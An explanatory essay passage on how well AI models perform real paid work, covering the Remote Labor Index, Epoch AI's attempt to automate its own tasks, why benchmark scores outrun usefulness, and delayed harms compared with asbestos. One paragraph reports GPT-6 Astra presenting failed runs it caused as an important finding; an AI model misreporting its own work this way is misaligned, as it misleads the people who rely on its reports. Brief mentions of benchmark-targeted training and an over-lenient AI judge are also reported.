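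Part of the increase came from how the models were used, not from better models. For the 15.8% result, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. The improvement is still relevant to employers because a business could use the same arrangement.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. Judges also had at most 20 minutes per project, so they could miss faults that a client would find later. Mazeika and colleagues found that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It also supplied a crude 3D model that didn't match the picture, which nobody could have discovered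 from the picture alone.

A 41.3% success rate doesn't mean that clients could save 41.3% of their money. If each attempt cost $100 in computing, a client would pay about $242 for each acceptable result (100 ÷ 0.413), plus the cost of working out which results were acceptable. The $242 is more than the median price of $200 but less than the average of $633, so AI would be a better deal for expensive projects if it succeeded on them equally often. A real client would also have to judge the results without a finished professional version for comparison, which the judges had.

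### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's test is closer to an ordinary job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

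Epoch graded the models' work against the requirements it sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch tested newer models in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

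Meeting 65% of a job's requirements doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn the wrong conclusion, however well Astra had done the rest.

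No model passed any task, but that result also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the success rate on the remaining tasks could stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work.

Luck probably doesn't explain the contrast with the Remote Labor Index. If Fable 5.2 had an independent 41.3% chance of passing each of 11 tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time. Epoch's tasks required more judgement about what was worth doing than the Index's did, and its models had no critic to send back bad drafts.

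AI can save time even when it fails a task. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report but only six to correct an AI's first draft. Epoch would record a failure, but the employer would still save four hours. If finding the mistakes took eleven hours, it would be faster for the employee to write the report from scratch.

### Why scores, demonstrations and investment run ahead

Epoch's results also show how much models with similar benchmark scores can differ in their performance at work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on that index but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work.

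Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can improve faster than economic results. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

Work is also often useful only above a certain level of reliability, and an average score hides that threshold. If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a modest improvement, while an employer might go from rejecting most of the work to accepting most of it. An AI system can therefore score well on benchmarks for years before it is useful, and then become useful faster than its scores suggest.

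Grading is another source of error. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge ranked the models well but overstated their success, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%. The problem may be getting worse. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

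Demonstrations are even less representative. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to make "the most impressive thing I can share". In one attempt, it produced a video that he thought was at the level of a human expert. But the model could choose a project that suited its strengths, which an employee usually can't. Mollick thinks AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

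Investment measures what investors expect. Hazan reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. The economist Anton Korinek argues that effects on employment may be "lagging indicators of a transformation that's already locked in" by this spending. The spending commits companies to building data centres, but it doesn't guarantee that customers will find profitable uses for them, as telecoms investors discovered with their networks after 2000.

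Heavy investment is therefore only weak evidence of usefulness. If 90% of useful technologies and 70% of useless ones attracted heavy investment after becoming this famous, seeing that investment would raise the probability that a technology is useful from 50% to only 56%.

### Costs that arrive late

A technology's harms, like its benefits, can be slow to appear. Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists heat, was immediately useful. From the late nineteenth century, manufacturers used it to insulate boilers, ships and buildings, and it probably prevented many fires. The damage it did to people's lungs took much longer to show.

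In 1930 the British factory inspectors Merewether and Price reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs. The scarring affected most of those who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years, but none who had done so for less than four. A factory that examined its workers after three years would have found no scarring. As with missing gains, a clean result at year three is almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous material has almost no chance of showing harm by then.

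Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears more than thirty years after exposure. British deaths from it rose from about 150 in 1968 to about 2,500 a year in the 2010s, although Britain had banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Productivity figures from the 1960s included the ships and buildings made with asbestos as output, but couldn't include most of these deaths because they hadn't happened yet.

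Lost skills could be one of the late harms of AI. Hazan describes a study of 244 consultants in which some handed entire workflows to AI and developed no new skills. Their employer might at first see only faster work, and notice the missing skills years later when the consultants had to catch a serious mistake or take over from a senior colleague. Anthropic found that companies using Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. A firm that stops hiring trainees saves money immediately but may be short of experienced staff ten years later. Employers could check for lost skills now by occasionally asking staff to do a task without AI and comparing the results with earlier years.
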